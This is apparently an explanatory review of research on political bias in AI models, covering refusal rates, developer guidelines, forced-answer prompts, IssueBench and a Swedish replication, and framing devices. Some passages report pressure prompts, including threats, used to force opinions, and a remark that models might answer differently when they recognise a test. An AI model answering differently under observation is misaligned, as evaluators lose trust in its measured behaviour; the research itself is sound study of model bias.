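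A verbalised distribution, such as "70 per cent agree, 30 per cent disagree", needs similar care when a model gives it as its own opinion. The percentages are generated text, not a measured frequency. To find out how often the model agrees, a researcher would still have to ask it many times and count the answers.

### What the companies want their assistants to say

Developers train their assistants to be careful with political opinions, partly because a direct answer is risky for the company. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the choice of how to respond as a trade-off. A journalist can quote a clear answer on abortion as the company's position. An assistant that agrees with each user avoids that problem, but it tells different people different things and can look manipulative. Declining avoids both problems but makes the answer less useful.

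OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Timoneda points to the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits" in the December 2025 version, which was still in force in July 2026. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI said that it encourages its models to answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully but without promoting an agenda. This rules out avoiding such questions, but it is less clear whether a model promotes an agenda by answering "yes" when a user asks whether abortion should be legal.

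Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. On political topics, Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, ask Claude to give balanced information by default and to use neutral terms instead of loaded ones. They say Claude should generally avoid "unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults, for instance to provide one-sided arguments for debate practice.

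That sentence alone does not require Claude to decline, because a researcher who asks for an opinion has solicited one. Other guidance goes further. Szczesny, in a blog post about the constitution, quotes a phrase about "professional reticence" on "hot-button issues". In a post on political even-handedness, Anthropic lists character traits that it trains into Claude, one of which is to discuss different perspectives on abortion, gun control and immigration "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides".

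The constitution also describes "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" given to avoid controversy as epistemic cowardice and a breach of Claude's honesty norms. Claude can avoid this and still withhold its opinion by openly declining to take a side. The constitution recommends restraint because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

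The honesty norms in the constitution apply to sincere assertions, in which Claude presents a claim as its own view. A persuasive essay written at a user's request is a performative assertion and need not match Claude's view, so by Anthropic's standard it is not a stated stance, even if every sentence in it is an explicit opinion.

Models don't always follow written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions and worse at avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent on the rules overall, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent on Claude's constitution.

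### How often current assistants state a view

In July 2026, Timoneda fixed the plan for an experiment with six assistants and 7,500 conversations. In the conversations about abortion, a scripted user asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer, without suggesting which answer they wanted. In some conversations the user revealed their politics first, and in others they opened with the question. Each topic had 50 conversations for every combination of assistant and type of user.

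Timoneda counts a reply as declining if it refuses outright or describes both sides without endorsing either. "I think both sides have real merit" counts as a position, because the assistant presents it as its own view. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each classified all the answers and agreed on 94 per cent of them. Both were also among the assistants tested, but the main results hold with either one as the only judge.

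The table shows the share of answers in which a model declined to take a position. The question about pineapple on pizza served as a comparison with nothing at stake. Its figures cover only the first answer, before any pressure.

| Assistant | Abortion, user's politics unknown | Abortion, all conversations | Pineapple on pizza, all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | 1% |
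| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 27% |

GPT-5.5 almost always stated a view on abortion, and the other five models almost never did unless the user had revealed their politics. Without information about the user, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.8 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), slightly above the range of 4 to 6 that Timoneda defined in advance as neutral.

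OpenAI's models answer much more often than in 2024, when GPT-4 gave Röttger and colleagues almost no valid answers, even under threats. Mistral's models seem to have moved the other way, from the most compliant in 2024 to declining 100 per cent of the time in the first column. The two studies used different questions and definitions, so only the broad contrast is reliable.

The pizza results make it likely that Claude and Grok can state preferences. Claude gave a view on pineapple in 99 per cent of conversations but declined to give one on abortion in 92 per cent. The evidence is weaker for Mistral and Gemma. Timoneda describes refusal on the pizza question as close to zero, but Mistral declined in more than half of the conversations, and the two judges often disagreed about its answers when the user had expressed no preference.

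How often models decline also varies by political topic. Claude declined 96 per cent of the time on Catalan independence, while DeepSeek usually took a position on it but mostly declined on abortion. On climate change, models most often answered by stating the scientific consensus as fact. A single refusal rate for "politics" would average over these differences.

Refusal rates also depend on what a study counts as a refusal. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how often models declined to help with political requests: 1 per cent of the time for GPT-5.5, 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 10 per cent for Grok 4.3. These rates are compatible with Timoneda's, because Grok will usually help a user argue for one side of a dispute but rarely gives an opinion of its own.

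Timoneda queried the commercial models through their APIs. The companies' chat apps can add instructions and filters, so app users may see different rates.

### The dispute over forcing

Most assistants decline to give opinions on contested topics, so a researcher who wants a position from each of them has to use prompts that force an answer. Researchers in some early studies saw this as a way to reveal opinions that refusals hide. Röttger and colleagues quote one study that described its forcing prompt as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". The reasoning is that post-training can teach a model to say "I don't have personal opinions" without removing its leaning. If that leaning still affects the model's summaries and essays, a test that accepts that reply will miss it.

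The forced answers give this view some support. GPT-3.5 and Mistral moved around within the left-libertarian quarter of the compass but stayed in it under all ten wordings. If forcing produced answers at random, models would scatter across the compass. Timoneda also cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which 25 of 26 models also fell in that quarter.

If the models tend to agree with whatever they read, that could explain part of this, because their positions would then depend on how the test words its propositions. One of the articles that Röttger and colleagues reviewed gave GPT-3.5 a version of the test with the propositions negated. The model stayed in the same quadrant but looked substantially more centrist, so the wording accounted for some, but not all, of its apparent leaning.

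Users also press assistants for an opinion. Someone who gets a list of arguments may well reply "just tell me yes or no", as Timoneda's scripted user did, and the assistant's response is part of its ordinary behaviour. Threats about a dying grandmother are harder to defend on these grounds. In Timoneda's experiment, ordinary pressure was also not enough to get an opinion from most assistants. Gemma gave no opinion in any of its 900 answers on abortion, and under pressure it replied that the question has no objective answer.

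*PoliticsBench* (2026) puts pressure on models through role-play over several turns. The models were noncommittal on many topics, but the role-play pushed some of them past their initial neutrality, and their broad political tendencies stayed fairly stable throughout. The role-play may have uncovered a leaning, or the role may have supplied one, since a character in a political scene has reasons to choose a side that an assistant lacks. Another study that Timoneda cites, by Bućan and colleagues, found that when the prompt assigns a persona, the persona, not the model, determines the answer.

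Röttger and colleagues make the main argument against forcing a model to pick a side. They write that if a model would not pick a side by default, the side it picks when forced does not justify conclusions about the model. Declining is itself a behaviour, and the one most users will meet. They add that the result depends on how the model is forced, as Llama 2's reaction to the threats showed.

Forcing a model to choose an answer can also exaggerate its leaning. Röttger and colleagues made answers repeatable by setting their models to choose the most probable next word every time. With that setting, a model that gives "agree" a probability of 0.26 and "disagree" 0.24 answers "agree" in every run, as does a model that gives "agree" 0.99. Sampling many answers at random, or reading the probabilities, would distinguish the two models.

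Both sides can be right about different propositions. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions when only a few words of the question changed, so its forced answers on those show little more than the effect of the prompt. When an answer stays the same across wordings, option orders and formats, a leaning is the more likely explanation, though it may not extend to other tasks. Timoneda cites work by Barmettler (2026) in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

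A study can avoid much of the dispute by reporting both how often the model takes a side without pressure and which side it takes when the prompt requires an answer. For Claude Opus 4.8 on abortion, the rate without pressure is close to zero, so publishing only its forced answer would wrongly suggest that users regularly hear that view.

Forcing models to give an opinion is still common in newer work, including tests with open questions. *Whose Side Are You On?* (November 2026), a benchmark, shows models posts by politicians and asks for a comment to accompany each one. The prompt tells the model to express "a clear opinion" and not to refuse "only because the tweet is political". A second model then labels the comment as support, opposition, neutral or not sure. This puts less pressure on the model than the Political Compass Test does, because the labels allow for a neutral comment. But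 a model that would normally decline to comment has still been told to give an opinion.

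## Stances in texts that models write for users

People ask chatbots for speeches, essays, blog posts and letters to the editor, many of them about politics. These texts can imply a stance even when the model that wrote them declines every direct question about its opinions.

A model's default stance on an issue is the one that most of its texts take when the prompt doesn't ask for a stance. To find it, researchers request many kinds of text on the issue and count how many support each side. One text is not enough, since a news article about a charge on cars might be more balanced than a speech.

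### From writing tasks to a default stance

The procedure has five steps:

1. Phrase an issue without taking a side, as in "the city's charge on cars".
2. Collect templates, which are writing requests with a gap for the issue, such as "Write a blog post about ___".
3. Put the issue into every template and give each prompt to the model.
4. Label each text as only pro, mostly pro, neutral, mostly con, only con, or a refusal.
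5. Check whether one label covers at least half of the texts.

An "only pro" text contains nothing against the issue, while a "mostly pro" text includes a reservation or a brief mention of the other side. "Neutral" covers both plain description and a rough balance of arguments. There are usually far too many texts for people to read, so a second language model labels them.

Suppose a researcher has 100 templates and tests two propositions separately: "The city should charge cars" and "The city should abolish its charge on cars". These counts are invented:

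| Label | "should charge cars" | "should abolish its charge" |
|---|---|---|
| Only pro | 44 | 52 |
| Mostly pro | 12 | 6 |
| Neutral | 30 | 28 |
| Mostly con | 8 | 8 |
| Only con | 4 | 4 |
| Refusal | 2 | 2 |

On the first proposition, the model has no default stance under the 50 per cent rule, because the most common label covers only 44 of the 100 texts. But 56 texts favour the proposition, so merging the two "pro" labels would produce a majority. On the second proposition, "only pro" passes the threshold by itself.

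The researcher can also calculate an average position, counting "only pro" as +2, "mostly pro" as +1, neutral as 0, "mostly con" as −1 and "only con" as −2, and leaving out refusals:

- Charge cars: (2×44 + 12 − 8 − 2×4) / 98 ≈ +0.86
- Abolish the charge: (2×52 + 6 − 8 − 2×4) / 98 ≈ +0.96

"Pro" means only that a text agrees with the proposition as written, so the model seems to support both the charge and its abolition. To find the model's position on the charge, the researcher has to reverse the sign of the score for abolition, from +0.96 to −0.96. The average of +0.86 and −0.96 is −0.05, so the model has no clear position on the charge and tends to write in favour of whatever the prompt proposes.

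Even consistent support for the charge on drivers would not in itself be left-wing or right-wing. A green party might support the charge because it reduces air pollution. A left-wing party might oppose it because a night nurse pays as much as a banker, and a free-market party might support it because it makes drivers pay for scarce road space. To describe the model's texts in party terms, the researcher needs to know where the parties stand on the same proposition.

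### How IssueBench turns real chats into test prompts

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure with 2,490,576 prompts. The next largest dataset in its comparison of similar tests has about 26,000. Röttger also led the 2024 experiments with the Political Compass Test, and the resulting paper recommended tests that resemble what users do.

The team started from 1.77 million opening prompts in five collections of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 picked out about 32,100 that related to politics, and software grouped the similar ones. The researchers discarded groups of spam, very toxic prompts and other unsuitable material, then drew one issue from each remaining group, for a total of 212. Fifteen of these are historical events, such as the Yugoslav Wars, and 14 concern digital technology. Another 25 are crimes or hateful ideologies, such as murder and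 fascism, and few people would want a model to be balanced about them.

The templates come from about 8,700 of the political prompts that asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each prompt with a placeholder and deleted any words that favoured a side, but kept the spelling mistakes. One user had asked for "a positive poeem about trump getting indicted" that included a particular insult, and the students reduced this to "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". This produced 3,916 different templates, including requests for essays, film scripts and "a very bad and chaotic rap".

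Each issue comes in three framings: neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad"). Combining everything gives the total:

212 issues × 3 framings × 3,916 templates = 2,490,576 prompts

The experiments used a sample of 1,000 templates, or 636,000 prompts per model. The researchers later found that about 250 templates would have given almost the same results.

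The study tested eight models from 2024 in November of that year and first posted its results in February 2025. In July 2025 it added two models from 2025, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok-3-mini, for the published version. Newer models have since replaced all ten. Llama-3.1-70B labelled the texts. When it made mistakes, it usually confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never confused support with opposition.

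### Default stances on 212 issues

The table shows the number of issues on which at least half of a model's texts had the same label under the neutral framing. It includes the largest model from each family. The "positive" and "negative" columns each add the counts for two labels.

| Model | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Issues with a default stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 69 | 44 | 180 |
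| Grok-3-mini | 59 | 78 | 37 | 174 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 62 | 76 | 33 | 171 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 67 | 65 | 39 | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 | 62 | 40 | 160 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 50 | 63 | 46 | 159 |

GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues (85 per cent). The stance was positive or negative on 111 of them, although the model was never asked to take a side.

That number needs some care because it includes issues that are hardly controversial, like domestic violence and the Holocaust, on which GPT-4o-mini wrote most negatively. At most 25 of the 111 issues are crimes or hateful ideologies, which leaves at least 86 others. Some of these are also hardly controversial, such as "helping the homeless". Others divide Americans, including "the use of gender-inclusive language" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", and GPT-4o-mini's texts consistently favoured both. It almost always wrote neutral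 texts on "the ethics of abortion".

The phrasing of the prompts may explain part of this contrast. "The ethics of abortion" names a debate, so an essay about it tends to cover both sides, whereas "the reduction of carbon emissions" names something a person could promote. But phrasing can't explain all of it, because the models consistently opposed the death penalty when the topic in the prompt was "the ethics of the death penalty".

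The models resembled each other closely. On a scale from 0 (identical mixes of labels) to 1 (completely different mixes), the average difference between any two models was below 0.03. The biggest exceptions were two issues about China. Qwen and DeepSeek, both developed there, often wrote neutrally about Chinese internet restrictions, which the other models' texts criticised. Qwen and DeepSeek's texts about China's political system were most often positive and almost never negative. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) found that a model's origin also helps predict its bias on American governance and foreign policy.

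### Comparison with American voters

To test whether these defaults favour a party, Röttger and colleagues used iSideWith.com, a website where millions of people answer yes-or-no questions about political issues. Twenty of its questions matched issues in the dataset. For each question, the researchers scored voters from −1 to +1 by subtracting the share against from the share in favour. They scored the models the same way, subtracting the share of negative texts from the share of positive texts.

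All the models in the comparison were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues. The average gap between models and voters was 0.27 for Democrats and 0.77 for Republicans. On same-sex marriage, for example, the models scored between +0.91 and +0.95, while Republican voters scored −0.24. On eight issues the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. Democrats were almost evenly split on the ethics of the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5.

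Small errors in the labels are unlikely to explain a gap this large, but there are limits to what it shows. iSideWith users choose whether to answer questions, so they may not represent all voters, and 20 issues are not a representative sample of American politics. The scores also measure different things for parties and models. A party scores zero if its voters split evenly between yes and no, whereas a model can score zero by writing only balanced essays. Calling a model "more extreme" than the Democrats therefore means that its texts agree with each other more than Democratic voters do.

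The comparison also doesn't show where the leaning comes from. Röttger and colleagues suggest that a model may write in favour of same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to be fair and kind, rather than because Democrats hold that view. Either cause has the same effect on a user who disagrees with the essay.

### Six newer models before the Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, repeated the procedure in Swedish with models from around the time of Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They took 97 propositions from three popular online voting guides, which match users with parties, and added ten of their own. They translated 77 of the IssueBench templates, for tasks such as writing opinion pieces, press releases and social media posts. Combining the propositions, templates and three framings gave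 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 across six models. About 1.3 per cent of the responses were empty, nearly all from DeepSeek. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the rest, and the researchers have not finished checking its labels against human ones.

The table shows the propositions on which one label covered at least half of a model's texts under the neutral framing.

| Model | Pro | Neutral | Con | Propositions with a default stance |
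|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 0 | 84 (78.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 0 | 70 (65.4%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 0 | 59 (55.1%) |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 31 | 22 | 0 | 53 (49.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 0 | 52 (48.6%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 0 | 49 (45.8%) |

Defaults were less common than in the older tests, except for GPT, whose default was nearly always neutral. The models also differed more from one another. In IssueBench, Grok-3-mini had more neutral defaults than GPT-4o-mini, but here GPT had 77 and Grok had nine. The language, issues and templates also differ, so newer models may not be the only reason for these changes.

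No model had a negative default (the "con" column in the table) on any proposition, even though the propositions include leaving NATO, leaving the European Union and abolishing the target for lower transport emissions. The six models are unlikely to lean towards all of these policies, so the prompts probably encouraged support. Bruinsma and colleagues give "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as an example of the neutral framing, but anyone who followed that instruction would write in favour of the euro. They also warn that the missing negative defaults may reflect the wording and choice of propositions.

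Results for two politically opposed propositions about gender suggest the same thing. On the scale from −2 to +2, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act.

Grok's results are easier to interpret, because all six models received the same prompts. On the third legal gender, it wrote 11 texts that were only pro, one mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con, and refused three times:

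(2×11 + 1 − 17 − 2×20) / 74 ≈ −0.46

On repealing the Gender Recognition Act it scored +1.92. Grok was therefore more conservative than the other models on both propositions, although one score is lower than theirs and the other higher. It diverged in the same direction on migration and crime:

| Proposition (shortened) | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
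| Deport foreign nationals immediately, even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Allow the deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

The differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves. If the wording pushed every model towards "pro", the other five may not really favour life sentences for teenagers, but the wording alone doesn't explain why Grok's texts supported them more. In Chalmers University of Technology's press release about the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, offers the explanation that Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, has said he wants the model to be closer to his own political views. The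 experiment did not test this explanation.

### No clear party preference in Sweden

The voting guides record each party's answer to the 97 propositions as −2, −1, +1 or +2. Bruinsma and colleagues calculated the average distance between each model's scores and each party's answers. Lower numbers mean closer positions. The table shows five of the eight parties in parliament, ordered from left to right.

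| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Centre Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, but some of the margins were tiny. GPT was less than 0.001 closer to them than to the Centre Party, and Grok was about 0.002 closer to them than to the Moderates, who lead the right-wing bloc.

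Eight parties form 28 pairs, so each model can be tested 28 times for whether it is closer to one party than to another. With so many comparisons, a few are likely to look significant by chance. The researchers applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. None of the differences remained significant, so the study doesn't show that any of the models favors the Social Democrats.

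The measure has another weakness when a model writes mostly balanced texts. No party has an answer of zero, so a model that scores zero on a proposition is 1 away from any party that agrees or disagrees, and 2 away from any party that completely agrees or completely disagrees. If the model scored zero everywhere, its closest party would be the one with the fewest "completely" answers, whatever its politics. This matters most for GPT, which had a neutral default on 77 of the 107 propositions.

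In the press release, Bruinsma says that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics. A model also scores near the middle if its texts are balanced, or if they favour left-wing and right-wing proposals alike.

The contrast with the American results has several possible explanations. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that political context matters, since Sweden is generally further to the left than the United States. The studies also used different models, languages, propositions and ways of calculating distance. To isolate the effect of the country, a researcher would have to run the same models through both tests.

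### Telling a model which side to take

A default matters less if users can easily override it. In IssueBench, GPT-4o-mini by default wrote positive texts on 167 of 212 issues when the prompt framed the issue positively, and negative texts on 197 when the prompt framed it negatively. The two least steerable models, Qwen-2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, took the requested side on only about 58 per cent of issues.

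Some of these failures are welcome, because when domestic violence or white supremacy is framed positively, the model has to defend them. Refusals were far more common with positive framings. Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused on 24 positively framed issues, but on only four negatively framed ones.

Models also partly complied with some requests. On 77 positively framed issues, most of GPT-4o-mini's texts took the requested side but included a point against it, and on 86 negatively framed issues it added points in favour. This might seem like interference to a user who wants a persuasive speech, but not to a teacher who wants an honest essay.

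The models' defaults still affected these texts. The more often the models wrote one-sided praise of an issue without instructions, the less often they wrote one-sided criticism when the prompt called for it. The correlation across issues was −0.58, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. For example, a user who wants an essay against gender-inclusive language may get a weaker one than a user who wants an essay in favour.

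The newer models in the Swedish study followed instructions more reliably. Between 83 and 93 per cent of their texts supported the proposition when the prompt called it a good idea, and 97 to 99 per cent opposed it when the prompt called it a bad idea. Because the models readily wrote opposing texts when asked, the absence of opposition under neutral prompts looks even more like an effect of the wording. Easier propositions may explain some of the improvement, since voting guides don't include questions such as whether murder is good.

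### When the prompt itself leans

If a supposedly neutral prompt favours one side, researchers can mistake the model's response to that slant for its default stance. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) tested how much this matters and extended the method beyond writing to seeking information and to sharing or asking for opinions.

The test covers immigration, climate change, the adoption of AI, and the conflicts between Israel and Palestine, between Russia and Ukraine, and between the United States and Israel on one side and Iran on the other. Chalkidis found 1,313 real prompts on these topics in the chat collections, too few to measure a model with. Of these, 629 shared or sought an opinion, 468 sought information and 216 asked for help with writing. He does not treat these proportions as typical of all chatbot use, but they suggest that a test limited to writing tasks misses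 much of what people ask about politics.

He therefore built two sets of 2,700 prompts. The first used templates, such as "What is your opinion on ___?". For the second, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote complete prompts after seeing a description of each debate and 20 real examples. In both sets, a third of the prompts were neutral and the rest favoured one side or the other.

Three people and three language models then each ranked the prompts in 120 groups by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Each group contained one real prompt, one templated prompt and one written by Claude. Judges could give ties, and a mean rank closer to 1 means they found that type of prompt more realistic.

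| Source of prompt | Ranked first by people | Mean rank from people | Ranked first by models | Mean rank from models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user | 39.2% | 1.25 | 39.5% | 1.71 |
| Template | 24.7% | 1.53 | 15.5% | 2.26 |
| Claude | 36.1% | 1.26 | 45.0% | 1.56 |

People found Claude's prompts about as realistic as the real ones, and the templated prompts less realistic. But they often disagreed with each other, and 83 per cent of their rankings included a tie. The language models agreed with each other much more and separated the templated prompts more sharply from the rest. A model that recognises a prompt as part of a test might answer it differently, but Chalkidis did not examine this.

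He then gave both sets to GPT 5.4 mini, and three other models labelled the answers by majority vote. The table shows how far the answers to neutral prompts leaned on average on three of the topics, where 0 is balanced and 2 is completely one-sided. They leaned towards urgency on climate change, towards Ukraine, and towards more open immigration.

| Topic | Prompts | Information | Opinion | Writing |
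|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Templates | 1.63 | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| | Claude | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine | Templates | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| | Claude | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Immigration | Templates | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| | Claude | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Across all six topics, answers to neutral templates averaged 0.48 points from balance, compared with 0.07 for answers to Claude's prompts. The figures for Grok 4.3 were 0.36 and 0.05. For GPT 5.4 mini, climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85 per cent of the total difference, so templates did not inflate the leaning on every topic.

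Chalkidis traces the problem to the phrase that fills the gap, which has to fit every template and still work when the researcher adds "being justified" or "not being justified". For Ukraine, the neutral phrase was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", but "invasion" sounds like a criticism of Russia. For climate change, it was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which implies that a response is needed. People who labelled the prompts also read a stance into some of the neutral phrases. Chalkidis had chosen the least suggestive versions available, and a phrase about "the severity" of climate change produced even stronger leanings.

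The templates probably overstate the default leaning, while Claude's prompts may understate it. Claude's instructions said that a neutral writing request should ask for "balanced, nuanced, even-handed content". A model that responds with a balanced essay is following the request, so the scores near zero in the last column don't show what it would write for a user who never mentioned balance. Many neutral information requests, such as one asking what the Kyoto Protocol was, also left little room for a stance.

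Some templates also make it hard to tell whether a model has followed an instruction. "Write a reply to an article about capitalism being good" can be read as a request for either agreement or a rebuttal. Chalkidis found this ambiguity in templates he took from IssueBench, so some apparent failures to take a requested side may be due to the prompt's wording.

He wrote his own phrases for the six topics, and the results don't show how many of IssueBench's 212 neutral issues have the same flaw. A researcher could check by giving each issue several neutral phrasings. If a model writes in favour of "the reduction of carbon emissions" but neutrally about "climate policy", its default depends on the phrase. The evidence for a default stance is much stronger when the model's texts lean the same way under every phrasing.

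## How a text implies a stance and what readers notice

A label such as "mostly con" shows which side a text favours but not how. Every writer has to choose which facts to include, where to put them, what to call things and whom to quote, and these choices can favour a side even if the text contains no opinion markers.

### One passage, seven changes

This invented news item is about the city's charge on cars:

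> In March the city began charging cars nine euros a day to enter the centre. Traffic fell by a fifth in six months, and four shops on the high street closed. "The charge is working, although some shops are struggling," said the mayor, Lena Ortiz. Paul Weiss, who chairs the shopkeepers' association, said that it was hurting trade.

Each row of the table makes one change that tilts the item against the charge.

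| Device | Change |
|---|---|
| Selection | Delete "Traffic fell by a fifth in six months". |
| Order | Put the closures before the traffic figure, and Weiss before Ortiz. |
| Length | After the closures, add "One had sold shoes there since 1961, and its owner let six people go." |
| Contested term | "In March the city introduced a driver tax of nine euros a day." |
| Attribution | "According to the mayor's office, traffic fell by a fifth in six months. Four shops on the high street closed." |
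| Quotation | "Some shops are struggling," said the mayor. |
| Tone towards people | "Ortiz brushed off complaints" and "Weiss, whose family has baked bread there for 60 years". |

Most of these versions could be accurate. The shortened quotation uses the mayor's own words but drops her main point. The version in the attribution row attributes the traffic figure to an interested party but still states the closures as fact.

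Even the original item isn't perfectly neutral. It puts the closures next to the charge, which suggests that the charge caused them, although the shops might have closed anyway.

Word choice is easier to detect than selection. The phrase "driver tax" is visible on the page, but a reader who sees only the version without the traffic figure can't tell that anything is missing. To detect selection, a researcher must compare the text with something else, such as a list of known arguments, the source material, or a second text about the opposite position.

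### Which arguments keep coming back

One way to study selection is to collect the arguments that models repeat. Wright, Arora and colleagues did this in *LLM Tropes* (2024), using the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. They combined each proposition with 21 descriptions of a person, such as "far left" or "upper class", and 20 instructions, then gave the prompts to six models, all now several years old. The models gave 156,240 answers, about 70,000 of them open-ended.

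They define a trope as a theme that recurs across answers and expresses a single idea, and they kept only tropes that justify a stance. To find them, they:

1. Separated the answers that supported a proposition from those that opposed it.
2. Split the answers into sentences and placed these in an embedding space according to their meaning.
3. Grouped sentences that were close together, and discarded very large groups and groups of fewer than ten.
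4. Took the sentence nearest the centre of each group to represent it.
5. Used a language model to remove groups that gave no reason, such as "I agree with the proposition".

The grouping step discarded 95 per cent of about 570,000 sentences. The procedure ended with 584 tropes, including "A just society ensures equal opportunities for all". Most of the tropes appeared in the output of at least two models, and models from the same family shared more of them.

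Wright and colleagues report similar justifications in language model output even when the stances differed widely. On propositions about social values, 32 tropes appeared whether the prompt described a left-wing, right-wing or mainstream person. One was that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances. In multiple choice, however, changing the person's politics produced starkly different answers.

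The overlap is between political roles. When a model writing as a far-right person and a model writing as a far-left person both supported a proposition, they sometimes gave the same reason. The method could not have found a trope used both for and against a proposition, because its first step separates supporting answers from opposing ones.

The method also can't find an argument that every model leaves out. If no answer about the charge mentioned night nurses, the method would produce no group of sentences about them. A list of arguments people make about the charge would reveal the gap.

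Two texts can also contain the same arguments and still differ in slant. In *Measuring political bias in large language models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore measured what a text says (its content) separately from how it says it (its style). Content includes whether the text discusses the closed shops at all. Style includes how positive or negative the words are, as in "four shops closed" compared with "four shops fell victim to the charge". They tested 11 open models on issues such as reproductive rights and climate change. The models' positions varied with topic and style, so a single left-right score would have hidden much of the variation.

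### Contested terms, length and tone

Opponents of a tax on inheritances often call it a "death tax", and supporters an "estate tax". Researchers have placed American news outlets politically by checking whether their use of such terms is closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Rozado, who studies political bias in language models, made the same comparison for chatbot text and found it closer to the language of Democratic legislators, according to a summary of earlier research in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025).

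Vocabulary by itself is weak evidence of a stance. A model may write "estate tax" because it is the legal name, and a speech against the tax can use the same name. The evidence is stronger when a model consistently uses one side's term even though a more neutral one is available.

*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) compared how often 18 models refused questions about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, how long their answers were, and how positive the wording was, with separate results for neutral, positive and negative questions. Most models favoured Biden, and the difference was among the largest in the Claude and Llama families. A refusal can also imply a stance. If a model lists one candidate's failures but declines to list the other's, it can appear to favour the second candidate even if neither reply contains a slanted sentence.

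Differences in tone are harder to interpret, because a sentiment score doesn't show whether a description is negative because it is unfair or because the facts are unflattering. Two politicians may have different records, so an accurate account of one can be more negative than an accurate account of the other.

Results about tone can also seem to conflict. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* summarises earlier research in which models answering in English preferred democratic leaders to authoritarian ones. But a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which Euronews reported in *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026), found that leading chatbots were far more willing to criticise democratic leaders. Both findings can be true, since a model might rate an elected president above a dictator but agree to write harsh criticism only of the president.

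There is less evidence about order. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives one reason order is hard to test. Models would rarely pass a test that required words such as "although" to appear in the same position in answers for both sides, because wording varies naturally even between balanced answers.

### Altered quotations and chosen sources

Quotations are easier to check, because a researcher can compare them with what the speaker said. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, had seven models write news articles from sets of ten short interview statements, each with a speaker's name. The statements came from the political left and right in five ratios, from 1:9 to 9:1. In half of the sets all the statements were explicit, and in the other half all were implicit. With five articles for each set, the total was:

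31 topics × 5 ratios × 2 kinds of wording × 5 articles × 7 models = 10,850 articles

The models were prompted to quote at least one statement without distorting its meaning, but 33 to 38 per cent of the quotations, depending on the model, put the speaker on the opposite political side. A comparable error would be to quote Weiss as welcoming the cleaner air when he had said that the charge was hurting trade.

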